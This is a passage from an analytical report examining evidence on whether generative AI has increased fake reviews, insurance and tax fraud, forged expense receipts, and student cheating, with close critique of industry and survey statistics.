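A paid reviewer can also write a false review by hand, so the share of AI-written reviews is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the fraud rate. A useful study would have to check whether the people who posted flagged reviews had been customers, then compare the result with a sample of unflagged reviews.

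### Ratings after new AI models

Lerman and colleagues tried to avoid the detection problem by looking for changes in ratings across 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They picked ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or launched a model, and ran a difference-in-differences comparison of the week before each date with the week after. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, were the comparison group because they are harder to fake.

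Unverified reviews became slightly harsher. Relative to verified ones, the share with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. If fake reviews caused the rise in one-star ratings, there would be roughly one extra fake for every 150 to 200 unverified reviews. The study covers only reviews that survived Trustpilot's filters and measures only the response to each event, so it can't estimate the total number of AI fakes.

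The researchers suggest that businesses are using AI to attack competitors. This would be a change from the older market, in which Amazon sellers bought only positive reviews. On Tripadvisor in 2024, 54 per cent of fake reviews came from businesses promoting themselves, and only 4.8 per cent were malicious. Lerman and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for the difference. Attacks may be safer because a platform can easily see who benefits from false praise, and filters may have removed most of the false praise before anyone could study it.

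The two kinds of review moved together in the week before each event, which supports the comparison. But several results are hard to reconcile with AI fakes. The number of reviews did not rise significantly. The researchers expected AI to make reviews more alike, but found no significant change in similarity. The effect was strongest three to five days after an event and then faded, although the new models remained available.

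Price cuts alone had no clear effect, which makes sense when text for a million reviews costs less than $100. The effect came from model launches, including that of o1-mini in September 2024. Output from o1-mini cost 20 times as much as output from GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and which could already write a convincing 33-word complaint, so review sellers had little apparent reason to wait for o1-mini. Trustpilot might instead have adjusted its filters around the launch dates. Lerman and colleagues think this less likely because the effect was concentrated among businesses with the fewest and the most reviews, but they can't rule it out.

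Fake reviews could seriously harm some businesses even if their average effect is small. Suppose a café has 20 reviews averaging 4.5 stars. Three fake one-star reviews would lower its rating to about 4.0 but would barely change the rating of a chain with 2,000 reviews. Lerman and colleagues measured ratings, not sales, so their results don't show how much business such a café would lose.

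## False evidence in insurance, tax and expense claims

Insurers, tax authorities and employers can ask for proof before they pay a claim, but the proof is often a photograph or document supplied by the claimant, and generative AI can now produce both. British insurers detected fewer fraudulent claims in 2025 than in 2024, but the total value of those claims was 14 per cent higher. In about a year, AI-made receipts rose from none to 14 per cent of the fake expense documents caught by one auditing company. In spring 2025, the US tax authority confirmed slightly fewer fraudulent returns in stolen names than in spring 2022.

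### Photographs instead of inspections

Insurers used to send an appraiser to inspect a damaged car. Many now ask the customer for photographs, because an appraiser can assess 15 to 20 cars a day from photographs but only three or four in person. These figures come from *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), in which the technology vendor VentaVid traced widely quoted statistics to their origins. The American insurer Allstate was assessing about half of all drivable vehicles from customers' photographs by 2017, years before ChatGPT. A photograph alone doesn't prove when or where it was taken. Nor does it prove that the damage is real and on the insured vehicle, both of which an appraiser can see in person.

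How much AI helps a fraudster depends on how much of the claim is false. Someone who invents an accident needs a damaged car, a date, a place and usually a repair bill. AI can make the bill and a picture of the damage, but the insurer can still call the garage or look for the other driver.

Exaggerating a genuine claim is easier than inventing one, because the accident, the policy and the garage are all real. The claimant only has to add a dent to a photograph or raise a figure on an invoice. A British government taskforce on insurance fraud also found in 2016 that consumers generally consider exaggeration more acceptable than making up a loss. AI editing therefore seems most likely to tempt people who would never stage a crash.

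Other claimants reuse a picture of somebody else's damage. In 2023 Verisk, which sells image-checking services to insurers, compared 768,000 claim images and found 1,967 duplicates, or 0.26 per cent. The duplicates were linked to 1,475 claims and about $5.3 million in payments, and one photograph had appeared in 44 claims. Software detects reuse by matching images, but a generator can produce a new picture every time. If fraudsters switched from reused pictures to generated ones, a form of displacement, insurers would see fewer duplicates and more AI images but the same number of false claims.

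Most of the cases that insurers have made public involve ordinary editing. Zurich's British business described fraudsters who find pictures of written-off cars on salvage websites and change the registration number, so the damage is real but the car belongs to someone else. Insurers have also received fully generated images, including one from a Norwegian claimant of glasses with three arms and one of water damage in Belgium that showed an extra window. German insurers have reported AI-generated X-rays sent to a pet insurer. These cases show that people submit fake evidence, but they are a poor guide to how good the fakes are, because insurers can only publish the ones they noticed.

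### Detected insurance fraud in Britain

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, publishes the main British count of insurance fraud. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the ABI, and those for 2025 come from *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026).

| Year | Detected fraudulent claims | Amount claimed | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|
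| 2023 | 88,100 | £1.14 billion | £12,900 |
| 2024 | 98,400 | £1.16 billion | £11,800 |
| 2025 | fewer than in 2024 | £1.34 billion | more than £13,600 |

In 2024 insurers detected 12 per cent more fraudulent claims, but their total value rose by only 2 per cent, so the average claim shrank by about 9 per cent. We might expect this if AI let more ordinary customers fake small losses. But in 2025, when ChatGPT gained an image generator that could forge a legible invoice, insurers detected fewer and larger fraudulent claims, so this explanation fits 2024 better than 2025. If AI instead helped people claim more money, that wouldn't explain the additional small claims in 2024.

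The ABI's method makes the value of exaggerated claims hard to interpret. The ABI counts a claim when the insurer has shown that it was probably fraudulent and has, for example, refused it or obtained an admission. It then records the full amount claimed. Suppose a storm does £10,000 of damage to a house and the owner claims £12,000. If the insurer discovers the exaggeration and rejects the whole claim, the ABI's total rises by £12,000, although the owner was trying to steal only £2,000. A small increase in people's willingness to exaggerate could raise the total considerably.

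Exaggeration is the most common type of fraud in the ABI's data. It accounted for £466 million in 2024, or 40 per cent of the total, and had risen by 10 per cent. If that 10 per cent refers to value, exaggerated claims grew by about £42 million while the total grew by £20 million, so all other types together fell slightly. AI editing could have contributed to the rise in exaggeration, but so could the rising cost of living, and the ABI doesn't record how claimants produced their evidence.

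These are also totals of detected fraud, with no count of all claims to divide them by.

Individual insurers have also announced records. Aviva detected £233 million of suspect claims in 2025, across more than 18,400 cases. This was the first total to include the brands of Direct Line, a large competitor Aviva bought that July, so it would have risen even if both companies had detected the same amount as the year before.

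Aviva's figures excluding Direct Line are more useful. The value of detected motor fraud rose by 39 per cent. Liability fraud, which includes injury claims, rose by 32 per cent in value while the number of cases stayed about the same. These increases are much larger than the 14 per cent for all British insurers, perhaps because Aviva's detection improved faster than its competitors' did. Aviva also reports more AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor claims, but doesn't say how many. It attributes the higher values to bills for repairs, replacement cars and injuries, often inflated with help from professionals who attach themselves to a claim.

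*Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that the insurer found 4,359 fraudulent claims in twelve months, worth a record £109.3 million. That is about £25,000 per claim, twice Aviva's average, so the two companies are probably catching different kinds of fraud. Rising repair costs also make a record in pounds more likely.

### Longer insurance records elsewhere

Dutch insurers have published comparable figures for longer. They count cases where an investigation established fraud, including lies told when buying a policy, and record the amount they would otherwise have paid. The table uses VentaVid's compilation of the industry's reports.

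| Year | Established cases | Payments prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7,762 | €98.8 million |
| 2017 | more than 11,500 | €101 million |
| 2019 | 22,376 | €96 million |
| 2020 | about 13,000 | €88 million |
| 2021 | about 13,000 | €85 million |
| 2022 | 10,563 | €80 million |
| 2023 | 7,976 | €86 million |
| 2024 | 9,070 | €95.6 million |

The value of payments that insurers prevented rose by about 20 per cent between 2022 and 2024. This does not by itself show an effect of generative AI, because the amount had been falling for several years before 2022 and in 2024 was still below its 2014 level, even without adjusting for inflation. The number of cases is a less reliable measure. It nearly doubled in 2019 because insurers found more people hiding information when they applied for insurance, and it fell in 2023 partly because insurers changed how they registered cases.

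Fraud totals from different countries cover different stages of an investigation, so we can't use them to tell where fraud is most common. In 2024 Italian insurers flagged 24.4 per cent of motor liability claims as carrying some risk of fraud, but filed criminal complaints about only 0.12 per cent. Dutch insurers proved fraud in about one claim in 1,042 in 2022.

The familiar statement that 5 to 10 per cent of all claims are fraudulent is no help as a baseline either. VentaVid traced it to interviews with American claims adjusters in the late 1980s. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an American industry group, applied a percentage from those interviews to total losses to estimate that fraud costs $308.6 billion a year across all types of insurance. Such an estimate rises whenever insurers' losses do, even if fraud has not become more common.

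### The 300 per cent rise in "deepfake claims"

Allianz announced in spring 2024 that cases "where apps were used to distort real-life images, videos and documents" had risen by 300 per cent. VentaVid gives the periods compared as 2021–22 and 2022–23. Articles about AI and insurance often report the figure as a rise in deepfake claims, but these cases were shallowfakes, which are genuine images or documents altered with editing software. Allianz mentioned deepfakes separately, as an emerging threat.

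Such a fraud requires little technology. In Allianz's example, fraudsters copied a picture of a tradesman's van from his business's social media page, added a crack to the front bumper and sent the edited picture to LV=, an Allianz brand, with a false repair invoice for more than £1,000. Investigators found the original picture online.

The dates also make generative AI an unlikely cause. The first period ended before ChatGPT's release, and the second ended long before ChatGPT could produce a convincing invoice. Some editing apps may have used AI by then, but Allianz's figure doesn't separate those apps from others.

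Allianz did not publish the number of cases, so a 300 per cent rise could mean an increase from 5 to 20 or from 500 to 2,000. It said that the amount of fraud it prevented in personal insurance rose by 29 per cent in 2023. If edited evidence had featured in 1 per cent of the fraud it prevented the previous year, a quadrupling of that part would account for only 3 of the 29 percentage points. Other causes, such as the increase in staged moped crashes that Allianz also described, would have to explain the remaining 26.

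### The share of claims with manipulated evidence

VentaVid looked in 18 national insurance markets for a measurement of how many claim photographs are AI-generated or otherwise manipulated, and found none. Insurers may have unpublished figures. VentaVid is a vendor with an interest in the subject, but its conclusion doesn't help it sell anything, because it discredits several alarming figures.

One figure is that 20 to 30 per cent of insurance claims now contain AI-altered media. VentaVid traced it to two company blog posts that both credit Shift Technology, a fraud-detection business. The original publication has disappeared, and the surviving wording is only that claims "may now include" such material. The figure has no sample, period or definition behind it.

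The best baseline is a Swedish industry review, which found that 5 per cent of the claims insurers rejected in 2022 involved manipulated attachments, such as receipts and photographs with a changed date or place. Nearly all of that year came before ChatGPT's release. If a Swedish insurer found the same share today, it would therefore not be evidence of an increase, even if AI had made every manipulated attachment. Nobody seems to have repeated the review.

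Verisk's figures for reused pictures come closest to a repeated measurement. In a 2023 study, Verisk found that 0.26 per cent of images were duplicates, and on a product page from 2026 it reported 0.5 per cent. The share has not necessarily doubled, because the first figure comes from a sample and the second from everything that passes through Verisk's network.

Verisk also surveyed 300 American claims professionals in March 2026, and 99 per cent said their companies had received manipulated or AI-edited documents. This does not show how common manipulation is, because even if it is rare, almost everyone who has seen enough claims will have encountered it. If 1 per cent of claims contained manipulated evidence, 99 per cent of people who had each handled 460 claims would have come across at least one such claim. If only 0.1 per cent did, they would need to have handled about 4,600. The question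 also did not separate AI from older kinds of editing.

The same professionals were less sure of their own ability to spot fakes, with only 32 per cent very confident that they could recognise a deepfake. Sixty-six per cent thought that fraud using digital media often or very often escaped notice. Both figures measure opinion, because the professionals can't observe fraud that goes unnoticed.

In a Verisk survey of 1,000 American consumers, 36 per cent said they would consider digitally editing a photograph or document for a claim, from 12 per cent of baby boomers to 55 per cent of Generation Z. People who would consider this may never do it, and some may have been thinking of brightening a dark picture. Verisk has no earlier edition of the survey to compare with, so the results can't show whether AI has made people more willing. In a British survey in early 2025 with a blunter question,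 11 per cent of adults said they would commit insurance fraud if they thought they could get away with it.

### Tax refunds claimed in stolen names

Tax authorities have some protection that insurers lack, because they can compare a return with what employers and banks report. In the usual tax fraud in the United States, a criminal uses a stolen name and Social Security number to file a return, makes up an income and the tax already paid on it, and asks for a refund. Automatic filters at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hold suspicious returns until the taxpayer proves their identity. If the taxpayer can't, or says someone else filed the return, the IRS removes it from processing and pays no refund.

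Generative AI is less useful for tax fraud than for insurance fraud, because a tax return consists mostly of numbers and a chatbot can't alter the records an employer has already sent to the government. Criminals can instead take advantage of records that arrive late. In the 2024 filing season, 20 million returns reported pension income, and for 15 million of them the IRS had not yet received the matching documents when the return came in. AI might help criminals more with faking proof of identity when the IRS asks for it, or earlier, with writing the phishing messages that steal the numbers for the return.

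The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reports how many of these returns the IRS has confirmed each spring. The table draws on TIGTA's *Results of the 2021 Filing Season*, *Results of the 2022 Filing Season*, *Final Results of the 2023 Filing Season* (2023) and *Final Results of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025). The counts are from early June in 2020 and 2021 and from early May in later years. Where TIGTA gives both figures, the rate is confirmed returns divided by all individual returns received by about the same date.

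| Filing season | Confirmed identity theft returns | Per 10,000 returns received | Refunds stopped | Filters in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16,237 | | | 196 |
| 2021 | 39,578 | 2.6 | $0.25 billion | 155 |
| 2022 | 87,311 | 6.1 | | 168 |
| 2023 | 87,591 | | $1.2 billion | 260 |
| 2024 | about 105,000 | 7.4 | $1.7 billion | 282 |
| 2025 | about 82,000 | 5.7 | $0.8 billion | 295 |

Confirmed fraudulent returns increased more than fivefold in the two years before ChatGPT's release. Pandemic delays make 2020 and 2021 hard to compare with later years, but they are unlikely to explain a rise that large. In 2023, ChatGPT's first filing season, the number barely changed, although the IRS had added 92 filters. It rose about 20 per cent in 2024, then fell in 2025 to 6 per cent below its 2022 level. The rate per return was also slightly lower than in 2022.

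The filters account for much of the rise and fall after 2023. IRS managers told TIGTA that one filter had wrongly flagged too many returns in 2024, before the agency had enough wage data. Another had flagged more than usual because a cybersecurity team added a long list of taxpayer numbers, nearly all of which the IRS removed before the next season. Prevention may also have improved. The IRS gives some taxpayers a secret six-digit number that anyone filing electronically in their name must provide. It issued 7 million of these numbers in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2024.

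Figures from the first weeks of a filing season are even less reliable. By early March 2023 the IRS had confirmed 12,617 returns, 31 per cent more than a year before, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2023). By May the two years were level, which is a reason for caution about the latest figure. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports about 19,000 confirmed returns by late February 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. The IRS says its filters selected unusually few returns in early 2025 and have now gone back to normal.

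### The $7 billion of refunds stopped

The IRS stopped $7 billion in refunds on identity theft returns in 2024 and 2025, according to TIGTA's *IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). This figure measures how much the IRS's filters caught and excludes the fraudulent refunds it paid.

Between 2022 and 2025, the IRS confirmed fewer returns as fraudulent but stopped more money. By late September 2022 it had confirmed 210,130 returns that year and stopped $1.6 billion, or about $7,600 per return. By late December 2024 it had confirmed about 185,000 and stopped $4.2 billion, or $22,700 per return. By late November 2025 it had confirmed 144,000 and stopped $2.8 billion, or $19,400 per return.

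The average refund tripled, but criminals can claim larger refunds without AI. The filters may also have raised the average. The IRS adjusts their minimum amounts, and a higher minimum excludes small frauds from the count. In 2024 it also updated filters for several tax credits and for returns that claimed unusually large amounts of tax already paid.

Changing the filters can easily change the totals. In 2024 the IRS widened its filters to cover a group of returns that some of the filters had previously ignored. TIGTA blacked out the description of this group. Selections from it rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that turned out to be legitimate rose from 22 to 50 per cent, so the number not shown to be legitimate rose from about 61,000 to 132,000. The IRS had made the change because it noticed more fraud of this kind, so some of the increase was probably real.

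Confirmed cases are also only a small share of the returns the filters select. Of the 4.4 million selected in 2024, about 2.4 million were legitimate, 185,000 were confirmed identity theft, and roughly 1.8 million were in neither category. If the IRS worked through that last group faster one year, confirmed fraud could rise sharply even if criminals did nothing different.

The official fraud total can also fall because the IRS is catching less fraud. The IRS department that stops fraudulent refunds lost 18 per cent of its staff in the first months of 2025. TIGTA estimated that this could let through about 24,000 fraudulent returns and $360 million in refunds.

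A separate IRS count, of returns claiming fraudulent refunds, rose from 177,493 in late May 2022 to 337,662 a year later and about 371,000 in late April 2024, then fell to 134,000 in April 2025. The IRS says the fall was mainly due to record-keeping, because a shortage of computer staff meant that some older returns due to be entered in 2023 were not entered until 2024. That delay would have made the 2023 figure too low, so it can't explain why the count nearly doubled that year. AI could have contributed to the increase, but TIGTA's audits contain no evidence that it did. IRS managers explaining a rise in fraudulent returns in early 2025 mentioned schemes publicised on social media, which can spread a false claim to thousands of people without a chatbot.

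Another total is the value of the fraud in the cases criminal investigators work on. It depends on how many investigators there are and which cases they choose. If they uncovered a gang that had falsely claimed $100 million over five years, the full amount could be counted in the year the investigation ended, even though most of the fraud happened earlier. Dividing the annual total by the number of tax returns filed that year would not give a fraud rate.

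Scams that impersonate the tax authority should be counted separately from false tax claims. When a caller claims to be from the IRS and demands payment in gift cards, the victim loses money but tax receipts are unaffected. The FBI would count such a call as government impersonation in its data. AI is more useful to that caller, who has to persuade a person, than to someone filing a false return. The two frauds can still be connected, because a caller who gets a victim's Social Security number can use it to claim a refund.

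### AI-made receipts

Employees usually have to attach receipts to expense claims, and popular image generators could not fake these convincingly until March 2025. AppZen, which sells software for auditing expenses, reported that AI-made receipts made up about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents it detected in September 2025, compared with none in 2024.

The timing makes this some of the clearest evidence that people adopted a new AI tool for fraud soon after it appeared. It is much weaker evidence that fraud increased, because employees could already alter a genuine receipt, submit the same one twice or fill in a template from a website. The table shows a hypothetical company that receives 100,000 expense documents a month. It had 1,000 fake ones in 2024, and the other columns show three possible outcomes for 2025.

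| | 2024 | AI replaces other fakes | AI adds to other fakes | Other fakes decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made receipts | 0 | 140 | 163 | 126 |
| Other fake documents | 1,000 | 860 | 1,000 | 774 |
| All fake documents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,163 | 900 |
| AI share of fakes | 0% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Fakes as a share of all documents | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

AppZen would report the same 14 per cent AI share of fakes whether fraud had stayed flat, risen by 16 per cent or fallen by 10 per cent. The figure does put an upper limit on how much AI could have increased fraud. Even if none of the people who used AI would have cheated without it, AI added at most 14 fakes for every 86 made without it, an increase of about 16 per cent.

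That limit assumes the software catches ordinary and AI-made fakes equally well. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of ordinary fakes but only 40 per cent of AI-made ones. If it detected 860 ordinary fakes and 140 AI-made ones, the true totals would be 1,075 and 350, and AI could have increased the number of fakes by as much as a third. The comparison with 2024 has a similar weakness, because software not yet set up to detect AI receipts would have found none.

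An employer could get closer to an answer by comparing expenses paid with company cards to expenses that employees pay themselves and claim back. The bank gives the employer a record of each card payment, and a forged receipt won't match it. When an employee claims money back, the receipt may be the only evidence. If AI has increased cheating, these claims should have grown faster than card expenses since March 2025, provided the company didn't change its rules on who gets a card.

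Even that comparison would miss much of the cheating on expenses, because a false claim doesn't always need a false document. Someone who takes a friend to dinner and describes it as a meeting with a client has a genuine receipt. AppZen's 14 per cent is a share of fraudulent documents, so claims like this are left out of both the AI count and the total.

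## Cheating in schools and universities

A chatbot can write an entire essay that passes for a student's own work. The share of student papers that the plagiarism-software company Turnitin flags as mostly AI-written rose from about 3 per cent in 2023 to about 15 per cent since late 2025. But American high-school students admitted to about as much cheating in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release as before it, and proven cases at British universities have not risen overall. The best evidence of an increase comes from comparing students' unsupervised work with their supervised work.

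### Which rule the student broke

Cheating means breaking a rule about how to do the work, so the same act can be cheating in one course and normal practice in another. Students disagree about which uses of AI count as cheating. In a July 2023 survey of 1,006 American teenagers, 60 per cent considered using AI for schoolwork to be cheating, as Langreo (2023) reported in *Teens Will Use AI for Schoolwork, But Most Think It's Cheating*. High-school students surveyed by Lee, Pope and Miles mostly thought that a chatbot should not write a whole paper, but supported using one to get started or to explain a new concept.

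Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, having used a chatbot to correct the grammar in 3,000 and to write another 1,000. If the university bans AI, 40 per cent of the essays break the rules. If it allows help with grammar, 10 per cent do, even though students used AI in the same way.

Rules on AI were rare before ChatGPT and are still patchy. Of the 319 courses at a large Texas university studied in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), 63 per cent had an AI policy by 2025. A new policy can turn something students already do into misconduct or make it acceptable. A fairer comparison over time would track conduct that broke the rules both before and after 2022, such as handing in work that somebody or something else wrote.

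### Cheating before chatbots

Cheating was common before generative AI. About 64 per cent of 70,000 American high-school students surveyed between 2002 and 2015 admitted cheating on a test, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). In a review of surveys by Newton and Essex, 29.9 per cent of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 per cent during it. Topaz and Bahl cite this review in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026). They also report that requests to the "homework help" site Chegg in five science and maths subjects nearly tripled from spring and summer 2019 to the same months of 2020. A comparison that starts in 2019 would attribute to AI an increase that came from moving exams online.

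Students also copied from one another. In the three years before ChatGPT, 6.86 per cent of the papers submitted to Turnitin overlapped with existing sources by more than 80 per cent, and most of these matched other students' papers (Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range*). Some of the matches may have been innocent, as when a student submitted a second draft of the same essay.

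Paid essays are harder to count than copied ones because an essay written to order has no source to match. Topaz and Bahl cite a survey of 14,086 Australian students by Bretag and colleagues, which found that contract cheating was associated with speaking a language other than English at home. If some of those students paid for essays to get fluent English, they could switch to a free chatbot without increasing the number of students who cheat.

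Most students had already cheated at some point, so the share who ever cheat cannot rise much. AI could still lead the same students to cheat more often, or to have it write a whole essay where they once copied a paragraph.

### What high-school students admit

*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared survey data on cheating from the same three American high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. It found that overall cheating had stayed relatively stable, with some differences between types of cheating. Pope and Lee told Stanford's education school that cheating was about the same or had fallen slightly (Spector, *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, 2023).

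The survey questions cover specific acts, such as copying from another student's paper, without using the word "cheating". This makes the results less sensitive to changing definitions, though students may still under-report. In 2019, between 21 and 30 per cent of students said they had paraphrased or copied a few sentences without credit in the past month. The 2023 figures were similar, according to Phi Delta Kappan.

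The 2023 survey was too early to show much. Around then, the research organisation Pew found that at most 19 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, as ABC30 reported in *Controversial AI ChatGPT didn't increase cheating in high schools, Stanford study finds*. If half of them broke a rule with it, and six in ten of those were already cheating in other ways, the share of students who cheated would have risen by less than 4 percentage points. A rise that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in three schools.

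A follow-up covered 4,354 students at six schools in about spring 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) concluded that AI had not changed the patterns of academic integrity. This is stronger evidence against an early surge, but teenagers have since used AI much more. In a Pew survey published in February 2026, 54 per cent said they used chatbots for schoolwork, twice the share a year earlier, and 10 per cent said they used them for most or all of it (Small, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, 2026).

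Nearly 60 per cent of teenagers in the survey said students at their school often use chatbots to cheat. This result, the survey's most quoted, measures how common teenagers think cheating is, not how many of them cheat. In a school of 1,000 pupils where 50 cheat every week and talk about it, all 1,000 could truthfully say that it happens often. Challenge Success (2026), the non-profit that Pope co-founded, reports that school staff also frequently say they believe cheating has increased, but the belief that pupils cheat can spread faster than cheating does.

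### What university students admit

Nearly all British undergraduates now use generative AI for assessed work. Surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, found that the share rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025 (Freeman, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, 2025). It reached 94 per cent in the latest survey, of 1,054 students in December 2025 (Stephenson and Armstrong, *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, 2026).

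That 94 per cent includes students who ask a chatbot to explain a difficult article and then write every word of the essay themselves. In the 2025 survey, the most common uses were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas, which many courses allow. A rise of 41 percentage points in AI use therefore doesn't mean a similar rise in cheating.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 20 and 34 per cent of college students have cheated with AI, according to some surveys that ask about it directly, using methods meant to make students readier to admit embarrassing behaviour. These surveys don't establish whether students did it once or habitually, and nobody could have asked the same question in 2019. If most of the students who cheat with AI would otherwise have copied from friends or from Chegg, even 34 per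 cent could be compatible with no increase in the number of students who cheat.

### Proven misconduct at British universities

Proven cases suggest that AI has replaced other methods of cheating. The Guardian sent freedom of information requests to 155 universities, and 131 supplied at least some data. The table combines the plagiarism figures from The Guardian's *Revealed* with the AI figures from NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*. The Guardian doesn't date the starting figure of 19, but its chart, as described in Learnopoly's *Revealed*, shows plagiarism peaking in 2022–23.

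| Proven cases per 1,000 students | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism | 19 | 15.2 | about 8.5 |
| AI misconduct | 1.6 | 5.1 | about 7.5 |
| Both | 20.6 | 20.3 | about 16 |

From the first year to the second, AI cases rose by 3.5 per 1,000 students and plagiarism fell by 3.8, which is consistent with students switching from plagiarism to AI. The projected fall to 16 is less reliable because it is based on early figures from an unfinished year, and many universities had no records for some years or categories.

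Cheating could also have risen sharply while the proven total barely changed, because AI use is harder to prove. An AI-written essay has no source that a tutor can show a disciplinary panel, as a plagiarised essay does. If universities proved half of all plagiarism cases but only a tenth of AI cases, for example, the true total would have risen by half between 2022–23 and 2023–24, from 54 to 81 per 1,000 students, while the proven total fell slightly.

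Turnitin's data also cast doubt on the idea that students have simply switched from copying to AI. Since April 2023, 6.16 per cent of papers have overlapped with existing sources by more than 80 per cent, compared with 6.86 per cent before ChatGPT. Wholesale copying has fallen by only about a tenth, although the average since 2023 could hide a steeper fall in the latest years. Proven plagiarism may have fallen faster because students use chatbots to reword copied passages, or because universities have moved staff to AI cases.

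### Exam answers from students who did not exist

A test at the University of Reading shows how much AI cheating could go unnoticed. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted unedited ChatGPT answers to unsupervised undergraduate psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to detect 94 per cent of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a grade higher than those of real students (Times Higher Education, *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus*, 2024).

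ISPR's *AI Turing Test* notes that this was a small test in one department, and that the AI did worse than students in third-year work, which needed more abstract reasoning. The test also didn't compare AI with older methods of cheating. Markers might equally have missed 33 sets of answers written by a paid graduate, so the 94 per cent figure doesn't show that AI made cheating harder to catch. The clearest change is in price, since hiring that graduate would have cost far more than using AI.

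The detection rate gives a rough idea of how many students cheated with AI. If universities caught only 6 per cent of them, the 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 would imply that 85 per 1,000 cheated. But a student who hands in ten AI-written assignments, each with a 6 per cent chance of detection, has a 46 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If all the students who cheated did this, the true rate would be only about 11 per 1,000. Both estimates may be too low, because noticing a suspicious script is much easier than proving misconduct.

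### Turnitin's flagged papers

Turnitin's figures cover submitted text, so they come closer to measuring cheating than surveys of AI use do. The table draws on Turnitin's releases, THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates for 65M Papers Illustrate Pervasiveness in Student Work* (2023) and IT Brief UK.

| Period | Papers | At least 20% AI text | More than about 80% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | 65 million | 10.3% | 3.3% |
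| April 2023 to April 2024 | over 200 million | 11% | 3% |
| From October 2025 | | | about 15% |
| October 2025 to April 2026, US higher education | 33 million | | 19.4% |
| Same months, UK higher education | 2.1 million | | 9.8% |
| Same months, Australian higher education | 3.1 million | | 10.2% |

The share of mostly AI-written papers barely changed in the detector's first year (Turnitin, *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data*, 2024), then rose about fivefold by late 2025 (Turnitin, 2026). If that timing is right, both Stanford surveys of high-school students came before most of the increase, so their results may not apply to 2026 even if they were correct for 2023 and 2024.

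Turnitin replaced the detector in the meantime, so some of the rise may come from better detection. Better detection could explain all of it only if the original version missed at least four fifths of the papers that the new one flags. False alarms could explain it only if the new version wrongly flags more than a tenth of human-written papers. An increase in AI writing is more likely, particularly since students' reported use grew so much over the same period. Turnitin has a commercial interest in reporting growth because it sells the detector, but it found none at first.

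American and British universities may differ in the same months because British students write more under supervision, or because universities in the two countries send Turnitin different kinds of work. Improvements in the detector can't explain the difference.

Turnitin flags about one submission in ten as mostly AI-written, but British universities were on course to prove AI misconduct against fewer than one student in 100 in 2024–25. A flag isn't proof of cheating, because some teachers allow AI text. Either teachers permit a great deal of AI writing or most students who submit it without permission go unpunished.

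### Gaps between homework and exams

If students use chatbots to do their homework, their marks should drop when they have to work alone. At Brown University in spring 2026, an economics class took its midterm at home with books and AI forbidden. The 59 students who completed the course averaged 95.7 out of 100 on the midterm and 48.8 on the supervised final. The professor, Serrano, concluded that at least 50 students had cheated. Many papers contained the same convoluted proof, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it the question.

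Topaz and Bahl tested whether anxiety, a harder final or bad luck could explain the fall. If so, students who did well on the midterm should still have tended to do well on the final, with a correlation between the two scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The actual correlation was 0.06, so midterm scores barely predicted final scores. AI-written answers would have this effect, but so would a final on substantially different material, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify any individual cheat.

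The case is also a poor guide to the overall trend. About 30 students usually took the course, but 86 enrolled after Serrano announced a take-home exam. Some may have chosen it because cheating would be easy, so those who cheated may have included students who already cheated in other courses as well as students who had not cheated before.

Large gaps between homework and exam scores can occur without AI. In *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses* (2023), a study of two online courses, students averaged 87 per cent on homework and 49 per cent on the final exam. They reported using the internet for about half of their homework and AI for 17 per cent. The researchers found Chegg solutions to nine of the ten questions on one online exam within about a minute each. Even before chatbots, average scores in two online courses were 10 to 20 percentage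 points lower when students were monitored by webcam, according to work by Dendir and Maxwell cited by Topaz and Bahl.

A change of exam format can look like an effect of AI. A Norwegian business course used take-home exams from 2021 to 2024 and a supervised, closed-book exam in 2025. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports, from the grades of 1,066 students, that the failure rate rose sharply in 2025. It also describes grades in the four earlier years as broadly similar, although ChatGPT was released during that period. If AI had been helping weak students pass, failures should have become rarer in 2023 and 2024. The take-home exam also allowed AI, so students who used it weren't cheating.

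*Argus* (2026), which describes a system for spotting AI-written homework, found that students with the lowest AI-detection scores averaged 73.6 per cent on exams, against 42.5 per cent for those with the highest. Students may have learned less because AI did their homework, or those who were already struggling may have turned to AI.

### Grades in courses where AI can do the work

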